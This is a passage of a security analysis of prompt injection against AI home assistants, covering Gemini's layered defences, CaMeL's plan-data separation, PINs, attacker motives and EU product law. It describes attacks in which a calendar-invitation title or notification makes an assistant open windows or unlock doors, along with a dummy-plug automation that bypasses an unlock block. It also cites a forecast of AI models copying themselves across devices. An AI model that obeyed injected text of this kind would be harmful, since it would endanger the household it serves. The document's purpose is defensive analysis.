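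The fourth layer is user confirmation before risky operations, which fails if the user doesn't understand the question. Finally, Gemini notifies users when it has blocked something. Someone who asks for a summary of a malicious file in Google Docs sees a yellow banner with a link to further advice. According to a Google help page, one malicious email may stop Gemini from summarising the inbox at all. An attacker could presumably send obviously malicious text just to block the summaries.

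#### The layers in 2026

By April 2026, Google had divided its defences into fixed rules and trained models, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). The fixed rules are confirmation, link cleaning and limits on which tools may follow one another. A central policy engine enforces them, and Google can change them by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. To update its classifiers, Google generates many variations of each newly discovered attack, trains on some and tests on the rest. It also runs simulated attacks with and without each defence to measure its effect. Gavish reports that fewer attacks now succeed but doesn't say what share still get past Gemini's defences.

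Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes newer defences for a version of Gemini that can browse websites and run code. Classifiers scan outside content before it reaches the planner, which decides what steps Gemini takes. Fixed rules outside the model then limit which addresses Gemini can open, "because no detector catches every injection attempt".

Google has also added an Action Safety Agent. Just before Gemini changes something on a website or in a connected tool, this agent compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. If the action has real-world impact, Gemini should ask for confirmation, even if the user has told it to always allow that tool. Such a comparison might have exposed the notification attack, because the user had asked to hear their messages, not to open a window. Google doesn't say whether the check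 covers home devices, and it gives no test results.

### Why detection is not enough for a lock

Training and classifiers work best against attacks that resemble known ones. SecurityWeek called defences inside the model "only a partial and probably transitory answer", because advanced attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Wang and colleagues reported low success rates, but they used 1,200 attack samples based on 12 known methods, so their results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to the random markers.

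Google uses several layers of defence, each of which may catch attacks that another misses. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% would if they all missed the same attacks. Their mistakes are probably related. Miggo's calendar instructions looked like ordinary requests, and text like that could get past a classifier, a reminder and the model's own training for the same reason.

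The attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. A hundred strange invitations would alert most people, but an attacker who doesn't care which home he gets into can send one to each of a hundred households.

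### Fixing the plan before reading any data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a short program with the steps to take. It never sees the emails, event titles or other data that those steps fetch. If a step involves understanding such data, the interpreter passes the data to the second model, which can extract a date or write a summary but has no tools.

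Here is how this would work with the calendar invitation from the Tel Aviv experiment:

1. The user asks, "What are my events this week?"
2. The planning model writes a plan to fetch this week's events and summarise them for the user. The plan contains no home action.
3. The interpreter fetches the events, including the one with the attacker's title, and gives the titles to the second model.
4. The second model may well follow the injected text, but it can only return words.
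5. The interpreter passes those words to the user, and the plan ends.

The window stays shut because the title cannot add a step to a finished plan. The title could still make the assistant read out a false appointment or an abusive message.

If the assistant gives the planning model the whole conversation so that it can interpret the user's "thanks", the planner also receives the earlier answer about the week's events, which might include the attacker's instruction. A real product would have to keep its earlier answers away from the planner, at least where they contain outside text, but it would then have trouble with a follow-up such as "move the second one to Friday". The benchmark for CaMeL consists of single requests, so the results don't show how well it would cope with this.

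The planner also reads the tool descriptions. An attacker who can write one can still influence the plan, so the maker has to control these descriptions.

#### Values that come from outside

Willison suggested a similar division between two models in 2023, but it didn't stop an attacker from choosing the values used in a command. If the user says, "Set the heating to the temperature in the landlord's email," the plan rightly includes a heating command, but whoever wrote the email chooses the temperature.

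CaMeL therefore attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, a term also used in Hardy's solution for the compiler. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. Under one such rule, the interpreter might accept a temperature from an email only if it is between 16 and 22 degrees, and ask the user about anything else. These are ordinary program checks, so persuasive wording in the email has no effect on them.

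#### Results and cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It completed 77% of them with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each request more expensive and would probably make a speaker slower to answer.

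None of the tasks involved controlling a home. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict rules lead to frequent approval requests, which people then tend to approve without thinking.

#### "Do what the note says"

A request is hard to protect when it leaves the choice of action to the data. Suppose a housemate writes a note in a shared app with instructions to turn the heating down, close the windows and let the plumber in at three. The user tells the assistant, "Do what the note says." The planning model can't list the actions without reading the note. But if it reads the note, whoever wrote it controls the plan, and that could be an attacker with access to the app.

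The assistant could refuse, but the request is reasonable and refusing would annoy the user. The planning model could instead write a plan with a fixed menu of actions, limited to controlling the lights and heating and closing the windows. The second model would report which of these actions the note contains, and the interpreter would carry them out within set limits. Instructions in the note could then turn the heating down but could not unlock the door, because unlocking isn't on the menu. The user would have to approve unlocking the door for the plumber separately.

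Most commands to a home are easier than this. "Turn off the kitchen light" names the device and the action and needs no outside data. The request to add all early dismissals from school emails to the calendar also fits a fixed plan, since the emails supply only dates. An instruction in a school email to open a window would have no effect, though a false date would still end up in the calendar. Separating the plan from the data should therefore limit a home assistant less than it limits an office agent that must carry out tasks described in emails.

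### Partial separation in Gemini

Google doesn't appear to use CaMeL's separation in Gemini. Google says classifiers scan emails and web pages before they reach the planner, so the planner still reads them. Google's rules on tool chaining limit what can happen next, but Gavish doesn't list the permitted chains.

*Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the danger as a combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to execute commands. An attack on a smart home needs only the last two, because an attacker can open a window without learning anything about its owner. Rules that focus on preventing data leaks will therefore miss some attacks on devices.

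Nassi and colleagues propose several rules of this kind. One would require the user's approval before the assistant launches another agent, once a tool has brought in outside data. To stop a delayed trigger, the rule would have to apply for as long as that data stays in the context. Rehberger got around a block that lasted only one turn. With the longer rule, a user who had listened to the day's emails would then have to confirm even a command to switch on a lamp.

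Another proposal is to run each session twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user whenever the outcomes differ. In the calendar attack, the user's "thanks" would open the window only in the run that included the invitation, which would reveal the problem. However, the early-dismissal request also correctly produces a different outcome when the emails are included, and the comparison can't distinguish changes the user wanted from changes they didn't.

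The researchers also recommend keeping each agent's context private and letting only the orchestrator launch other agents. These two rules would not be enough to stop the calendar attack, because the calendar agent would still pass its output, including the event title, to the orchestrator. The researchers forecast that five defences together would leave none of the 14 scenarios above medium risk.

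### Limits on the action itself

A limit on the device works no matter how the attacker's words reached the assistant. The most familiar limit is a PIN. Google Assistant required one of four to ten digits to unlock a door by voice. The lock maker Tedee explains the need for it with an imaginary burglar who phones an empty house and asks for the door to be unlocked. The answering machine plays his request aloud, and a smart speaker beside it hears him.

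Owners may have to set up PIN protection themselves. Homey, which makes a smart-home hub, tells owners in *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* to switch on the feature, choose a code and then select the devices to protect, such as locks, alarms and garage doors. Any device they forget to select will not be protected by a PIN.

A spoken four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if the lock allows three attempts, a guesser has a 0.03% chance of getting in. If it allows unlimited attempts, an attacker playing one code every ten seconds through a loudspeaker could try them all in about 28 hours. Sugawara's team showed that one smart lock did allow unlimited guesses. A spoken PIN is also easy to overhear.

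PINs work best against attacks by sound, because the attacker usually doesn't know the code. But injected text could make the assistant ask the owner for the PIN on a pretext such as a routine security check. As with a confirmation question, trusted software outside the model should ask for the code, and the model should never receive it.

#### What the assistants allow by default

Gemini now refuses some actions on security devices. Google says the Gemini mobile app can't unlock a door and instead opens or links to the Google Home app. Google also warns that home controls are "for convenience only" and that people should not rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could cause injury. A community specialist on Google's Nest forum said the same restriction applies to opening a garage door. One suggested alternative was to switch back to the older Google Assistant.

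The restriction seems to be partly technical. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that they can no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation with actions that require a PIN. Its help page still lists the old commands, though. Refusing is still a stronger default than asking for a PIN, because an attacker can't trick the owner into revealing a code that Gemini doesn't accept.

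In the Google Home app, some locks require a passcode to unlock remotely. According to Google, the owner can avoid typing it each time by enabling one-tap unlock, which stores the passcode on their phone. The owner still has to tap the lock on the screen.

Amazon and Apple also treat unlocking as a special case. According to Amazon's documentation for lock makers, voice unlocking is off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app and sets a PIN. Users may have to unlock their iPhone before Siri will operate a door lock, according to Apple's instructions. Both rules predate Alexa+ and Siri AI, so they are weaker evidence of how the new assistants behave when they plan several actions on their own.

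These restrictions mainly cover doors. A motorised ground-floor window or shutter can be just as useful to a burglar, but neither is among Google's examples. The main protection for those devices is the confirmation that Google introduced after the calendar attack.

#### When another agent gives the command

Google announced Home MCP on 16 September 2026 (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*). It lets agents such as Claude and OpenClaw control Google Home devices through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. If one of these agents reads a malicious web page, Gemini's classifiers presumably don't scan the page, so the household depends on whatever defences the agent has.

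Google's limit on the action still works when the owner connects an agent such as Claude. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that Google blocks all such agents from unlocking connected doors. The service is in early access for US subscribers to Google's most expensive home plan and requires a Google Cloud project to set up, so few homes have it yet.

#### Getting around the limit

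Owners can undo these protections by accident. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on the forum of the device maker Wyze, a user named Joe complained that he could no longer unlock his door from the car. Google Assistant had asked for his PIN and then opened the lock, but Gemini didn't support this. A reply suggested setting up an automation in the Wyze app to unlock the door whenever a spare smart plug, with nothing connected to it, came on. The owner could then unlock the door by asking Google to switch on the plug.

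Google treats this as a command to a plug, so neither the block nor the PIN applies. Any injected instruction that can switch on the plug can now unlock the door. To prevent this, the lock itself has to enforce the restriction, for example by refusing to unlock through an automation unless the owner has approved it on their phone.

#### Countdowns, undo and physical limits

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown before an action, with a button to cancel the action. They recommend this only as a last resort because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. The countdown doesn't help if the user doesn't see it, such as when their phone is in their pocket or the countdown appears on a kitchen display while nobody is home.

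After acting, the assistant should report what it did and offer a way to reverse it. This works well for a light or a boiler but poorly for a door, because locking it again doesn't remove a burglar who is already inside.

Some limits should be built into the device. A boiler can cut out at a maximum temperature, and a window can have a mechanical stop that lets it open far enough for air but not for a person. The controller or the hardware enforces these limits regardless of what the assistant tells the device to do. They can't prevent a false command, but they limit the damage, even if an attacker has taken over the assistant's account or the device's cloud service.

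### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. He advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider whether an LLM is suitable at all if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Google takes a similar view. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

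Google and Willison draw different conclusions about products. In an earlier post, Google did not expect any single defence to solve the problem and proposed combining automated attack tests, monitoring, heuristic defences and standard security engineering. Willison agreed that no single defence would solve it, but doubted that heuristic defences would be enough to deploy such systems responsibly.

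The optimistic view is that engineers can make the system safe even if the model stays vulnerable. The best evidence is CaMeL, whose second model is still open to injection but can't choose a tool because the interpreter doesn't let it. Schneier's expectation that somebody will eventually separate the data path from the control path also supports this view.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as removing the flaw. David C is right about the model, and CaMeL's results don't contradict him. Debenedetti and colleagues show that a system can still guarantee certain things if the user's request determines the plan. Neither side has a safe way to carry out "do what the note says" when an attacker might have written the note. Losing that ability seems acceptable for a home assistant, because people can name the device they want to operate. A maker that can't yet build a system with these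 guarantees can keep locks and ground-floor windows out of the assistant's control.

### The attacks set against the defences

The table assumes that the attacker wants to unlock a door, that the lock allows only a few PIN attempts, that trusted software draws the confirmation box on the screen, and that the planner never receives outside text from earlier turns. "Checks on the sound" covers voice matching, tests for live speech and filters at the microphone. The table leaves out using the scene to judge who is speaking, which PromptShield-Home tested, because it is not reliable enough.

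A fixed plan doesn't stop a command played by a television, because the assistant mistakes the command for the user's request and plans to carry it out. Sound checks don't stop instructions written in an invitation. Removing the assistant's access to the lock prevents both attacks from unlocking the door, but someone could still deceive the owner into opening it by hand. When a request is misrouted to an attacker's app, the app gives the owner false information or asks for the PIN and never sends the lock a command, so this attack needs a different remedy, such as stricter rules on app names.

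| Attack | Checks on the sound | Detectors and model training | Plan fixed before reading data | Spoken PIN | Tap on a screen | Lock excluded from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech from a television or the Echo's own loudspeaker | Hinders | Untouched | Untouched | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Ultrasound or laser | Hinders | Untouched | Untouched | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Altered song or speech played aloud | Hinders | Hinders | Untouched | Stops | Stops | Stops |
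| Altered recording sent as a file | Untouched | Hinders | Stops | Hinders | Hinders | Stops |
| Poisoned calendar invitation | Untouched | Hinders | Stops | Hinders | Hinders | Stops |
| Notification with an unwitting "yes" | Untouched | Hinders | Stops | Hinders | Hinders | Stops |
| Faked message that persuades the owner to open the door | Untouched | Hinders | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
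| Request misrouted to an attacker's app | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

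## What an attacker gains, and who must prevent it

A false command to an oven could start a fire, whereas one that switches on a lamp is only a nuisance. How well an assistant has to resist attacks therefore depends on which devices it controls and who might want to misuse them. The law also has to specify which company must prevent the attack, because the device that carries out a false command may not be defective.

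### What a false command does to each device

Nassi and colleagues graded the effect on a user's daily life by how easily the user could reverse it. Opening a window got a low grade because the user can close it, but closing it doesn't recover anything stolen while it was open. The table therefore lists both the command and the harm it causes, ordered by judgement from least to most serious for an ordinary house.

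| Device and false command | Can the owner undo it? | Worse in an empty house? | Does it need a second step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on or off | Yes | Slightly, because they may stay on for days | No |
| Blinds or shutters open | Yes, but not what someone has already seen | Less so for privacy, more so if the view shows that nobody is home | Someone has to look in |
| Heating on, off or too high | Usually, apart from the cost | Yes, because nobody notices | No |
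| Camera off | Yes, but the missing footage is lost | Yes | Usually a burglar |
| Alarm disarmed | Yes, if the owner notices in time | Yes | A burglar |
| Ground-floor window open | The window yes, a theft or rain damage no | Yes | A burglar, though not for rain |
| Door unlocked | The lock yes, a theft or assault no | Yes for theft, no for violence | Someone at the door |
| Oven on | The heat yes, a fire no | Yes for the building, no for people asleep inside | Nobody on site, but something that can burn |

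The oven is last in the table because it can do serious harm without anyone going to the house. Nassi and colleagues did not test an oven, but they reserve their top safety grade for life-threatening results, such as an attacker hijacking a car while someone is driving it. A house fire would belong in the same grade. Some ovens accept a remote start only after a person has enabled it on the appliance, which would move them well up the table, towards the less serious cases.

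The severity of an attack on heating is hard to grade. Nassi and colleagues count a loss of less than $100 as minor, and running a boiler for a few days probably costs about that. If an attacker turns the heating off during a hard frost while the owners are away, the pipes may burst, and repairs could cost more than $10,000, where the researchers' highest financial grade begins. An overheated bedroom could also harm a baby or a frail person who can't leave it.

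An attacker can more easily use a false command to switch a camera off than to watch through it, because the video normally goes to the owner's account. In the Tel Aviv experiment, the researchers got live pictures without using a home camera, by making the phone join a Zoom call.

### One account with authority over many devices

Suppose a household has a lock, a boiler and a window controller from three manufacturers, each with its own strong password. An attacker who wants to control all three has to break into each one separately. Once the owner links them to an assistant, the assistant's account holds a credential for each. If the assistant can also read emails and calendar invitations, the safety of the lock depends partly on how it handles a message from a stranger.

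By contrast, a conventional flaw can expose devices in many homes at once. *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* (Tech Times, February 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own vacuum cleaner with a games controller. He used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then accepted his access token for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see floor plans and, in some cases, live camera and microphone feeds. Encryption did not prevent this because the servers gave him access.

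A poisoned invitation can expose every type of device in a home, whereas DJI's flaw exposed one type of device in thousands of homes. The attacker can also send the same invitation to other homes. After an incomplete first attempt, DJI fixed its flaw by correcting the permissions on its servers, but the makers of the lock, boiler and window in the example have no equivalent fault to correct.

#### Automations that pass a command on

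An automation is a rule that operates one device in response to another device or a sensor. Suppose an owner doesn't let the assistant control the window but has a rule that opens it when the living room gets warmer than 25 degrees. An attacker who can only turn up the heating can still open the window, though it may take an hour. The sensor's reading is correct and the rule works as the owner intended, so the home's software has no fault to report.

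To find these routes, the owner can begin with R₀, the set of devices that the assistant may operate without further approval. The next step is to add every device that the home's rules would operate as a result:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {devices that a rule operates because of what a device in Rₖ does}

The owner repeats this until a round adds nothing. In the example, R₀ contains the heating, and the first round adds the window. If another rule switches off the alarm's motion sensor whenever the window is open, the second round adds the alarm.

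If the lock appears in the final set, keeping it out of the assistant's control does not protect the door. A Wyze forum member suggested using a spare smart plug as a way to unlock a door, and that setup would add the lock to the set in the first round. The published experiments operated their target devices directly, so they don't measure how often this kind of chain succeeds.

### Who would want to do it

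Nassi and colleagues list burglars, marketers, detectives, coworkers, spouses and obsessive fans among the people who might attack an assistant's user. Only some of them would have a reason to operate the user's devices.

A stranger who sends messages to thousands of people gains little from switching on their boilers. He could demand money to stop, but the owners could disconnect their boilers from the assistant. The emails and passwords he might obtain through the same assistant are worth more and don't require him to know anything about the house. For a stranger who only wants to cause damage, heating and ovens are the obvious targets because he can turn them on remotely.

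A burglar has to be at the house, and a calendar invitation gives him little control over when the window opens. It opens when the user thanks Gemini, which may happen at breakfast with the whole family in the room. If the user thanks Gemini on a train, the house may be empty, but the burglar has to be waiting outside or have some way to learn that the window is open. He can choose the moment by playing a command through a door or aiming a laser at a speaker, but he then has to be near the house, where he could break in with a crowbar instead. A false command is quieter and leaves no broken lock, which might make it harder for the victim to convince the police or an insurer that a burglary took place. That advantage would matter most to a burglar with one valuable target.

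#### People who know the household

A partner or former partner knows the devices and the daily routine, and may also know the PIN and have recordings of the other person's voice. Such an attacker may only want to frighten that person, and can use even the lights to do it, for example by making them go off at three every night.

An attacker who installed the devices often doesn't need an injection, because he may still own the account and be able to give real commands through the app. Injection becomes useful to him after he loses that access. It also helps him deny what he did, because the device's log shows an ordinary command from the victim's own assistant.

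*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) examines the technical reasons why current devices give abusers more power than victims of intimate partner violence (IPV). It argues that designers are wrong to assume the home is absolutely safe, because these victims are harmed at home. It ends with a list of properties for "abuse-resistant" devices.

Several of the defences against false commands assume that the account owner is not the attacker. A request for approval on the owner's phone protects the household from a stranger, but an abusive owner can approve the request himself. A PIN has the same weakness if he chose it. A fuller log of commands would help a victim show what happened, but it would also let an abuser with access to the account follow the victim's movements around the house.

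A manufacturer could reduce the problem by letting every adult in the home see who has access and making it easy to remove someone. Removal can be risky if the abuser receives a notification or finds that his app has stopped working. A victim may therefore want advice from a domestic-abuse service before changing the settings.

### How often it happens

As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed criminal case in which someone used prompt injection to operate a device in another person's home. The known examples are demonstrations by researchers on their own equipment or with volunteers. In August 2025, Andy Wen of Google called real-world prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare". He also expected the problem to be "with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, but hoped that everyday users would eventually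 not have to worry about it much.

Wen is in a better position to know than most people, since Google can examine the messages its classifiers block. But Google has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, and it can't count attacks that its classifiers miss and nobody reports. His statement is more than a year old and came before SafeBreach published the notification attack.

Public databases and news reports can make the attacks look more common than they are. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection*. Its AI-generated explanation classes the Tel Aviv experiment as an incident because the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated", so counting such entries as crimes would give the wrong total.

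Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu*, a Bosnian news article about the notification attack, claims that the attack gave the phone's owner no audible or visible warning. But the owner had to answer a spoken question for the attack to work.

#### Compared with botnets

There is far more evidence of criminals taking over home devices by conventional means than by false commands. Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of them in 2016. In July 2025, Google said that another network of infected devices, BadBox 2.0, contained more than 10 million, many of them cheap streaming boxes. In *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Barrett (2026) reports research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across poorly secured gadgets. That is a forecast about taking over devices, so it isn't evidence of attacks that use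 false commands.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because botnets are much easier to detect. Researchers anywhere can record an infected device scanning the internet for other victims or sending traffic to a target. A false command produces one normal message from an assistant to a device. The evidence of its origin is in the assistant's context, which the maker may not have kept. The owner may also blame the odd behavior on a glitch, as people in the Echo experiments did.

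A rough calculation shows what the lack of reports can and can't rule out. Suppose that one victim in a thousand recognises the attack and makes it public. If attackers had operated devices in 10,000 homes, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

If they had done it in 100 homes, the chance would be

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. A large campaign by strangers would probably have become public by now. A few dozen former partners could be doing this without any public record, particularly since they would choose actions the victim would struggle to prove.

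### What product-security law requires

Most advice on smart-home security concerns the devices. Stoddard (2026), in *Could your smart home devices be hacked?*, recommends strong passwords, software updates and disabling unnecessary features. Passwords and updates don't protect against a poisoned invitation, but disabling features helps if the owner turns off the assistant's access to the front door.

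British law has a similar emphasis. Since April 2024, the UK's product-security regime has required makers of consumer connected devices to avoid shared or easily guessed default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. These duties are based on EN 303 645, a broader standard for consumer devices from the European standards body ETSI.

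A window controller can satisfy all three duties and still open the window on a false command. The duty to publish a contact helps when it applies to the assistant's maker, because researchers then know where to report an attack. EN 303 645 also calls for devices to validate the data they receive, but this normally means checking that the data has the expected form, so a false "open" command would pass.

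#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is much broader. It covers hardware, software and any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to function. The servers that interpret requests to a smart speaker therefore count as part of the product. This matters because prompt injection succeeds on those servers, and the speaker itself may have no flaw.

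The Act takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. This includes products that they sold before the rest of the Act applies.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the security requirements, and manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Consumers will also be able to enforce the rules through collective legal actions.

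The Act lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products, alongside smart locks, security cameras and alarms. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that manufacturers may certify compliance themselves for most products, such as a connected coffee machine. Important products must meet the same security requirements but face a stricter assessment.

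The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the assistants in this category as those that process spoken or written requests in natural language and use them to give access to other services or control connected devices in homes. Smart speakers with a built-in assistant qualify, as do standalone assistants that fit this definition. A smartphone generally does not become an important product just because it contains software of a listed type.

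The classification of the Gemini phone app, which both the calendar and notification attacks used, is less certain. The app fits the wording, but classification depends on a product's core function, and Google could argue that home control is a minor part of what the app does.

#### Whether a false command counts as a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An assistant that opens a window because of an event title has a susceptibility in the ordinary sense, even if its code has no programming error. On this reading, the assistant's maker has to deal with it rather than the window's maker, because the weakness is in the assistant.

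Another, more relevant requirement is that products protect the integrity of data and commands against "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". The assistant's maker could argue that nobody altered the command, which travelled intact from the assistant to the window. The user could answer that they asked only about the week's events, and that the attacker manipulated what the assistant did with this request. The user's argument fits the purpose of the rule better, but the wording more naturally describes tampering with a command than inventing one. A court or regulator may have to decide.

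The duty to prevent unauthorised access is a weaker fit. The assistant had authority to operate the window, and the attacker never logged in.

From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products in Europe with known exploitable vulnerabilities if their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Experts know that language models can follow injected instructions, and David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent this. If prompt injection counts as a vulnerability, a strict reading of the rule might keep every LLM-based assistant off the European market.

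A more workable reading would treat a particular attack, such as the delayed trigger in a calendar title, as a vulnerability that the maker must fix without delay, and the general weakness as a risk that the maker must assess and limit. The Act supports this reading because it requires security appropriate to the risk and measures that reduce the impact of an incident. One such measure could be to keep a lock out of the assistant's control.

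#### What the reporting duty will reveal

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The reporting duty could eventually produce better figures than Wen's general statement, but it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission. Neither the Tel Aviv demonstration nor SafeBreach's would have qualified. If a real attack looks like an ordinary command and the maker has no record of the text behind it, the maker will not have the evidence that triggers the duty. From December 2027, the Act will require products to record and monitor relevant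 internal activity, which might supply that evidence, but users must be able to opt out.

#### Standards for assistants

Technical standards will decide much of what these general duties mean in practice. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft from July, has clauses on access control and authentication for functions "whose use can cause harm". Other clauses cover limiting each component to the permissions it needs, checking and cleaning outside data, and logging events according to risk.

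The clauses on harmful functions look the most promising for a lock or an oven, because such a check can work even if the assistant misidentifies who is giving the order. Authenticating the account alone would not be enough, since in the calendar attack the right user had logged in to the right account.

CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* gave September to November 2026 as the expected approval period for the drafts. If the EU then recognises this one as a harmonised standard, a maker that follows it can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A separate ETSI standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, already lists indirect prompt injection as a threat, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The older rules for home devices concentrate on passwords and updates.

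#### The device maker's share

The maker of the window or oven may have its own duties, even though it is not responsible for the assistant's mistake. Under the Act, manufacturers must assess the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use, including the environment in which it operates. A company that advertises that its oven works with Alexa can easily foresee a false command from Alexa. It could require someone to enable remote start on the oven itself, which would also protect against a hacked account.

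A motorised window may get less scrutiny than its place in the table suggests. The Commission's category for security products covers devices that protect physical security at home, such as locks and alarms. A window motor sold for ventilation probably falls outside it, in which case its maker can certify it the same way as a coffee machine.
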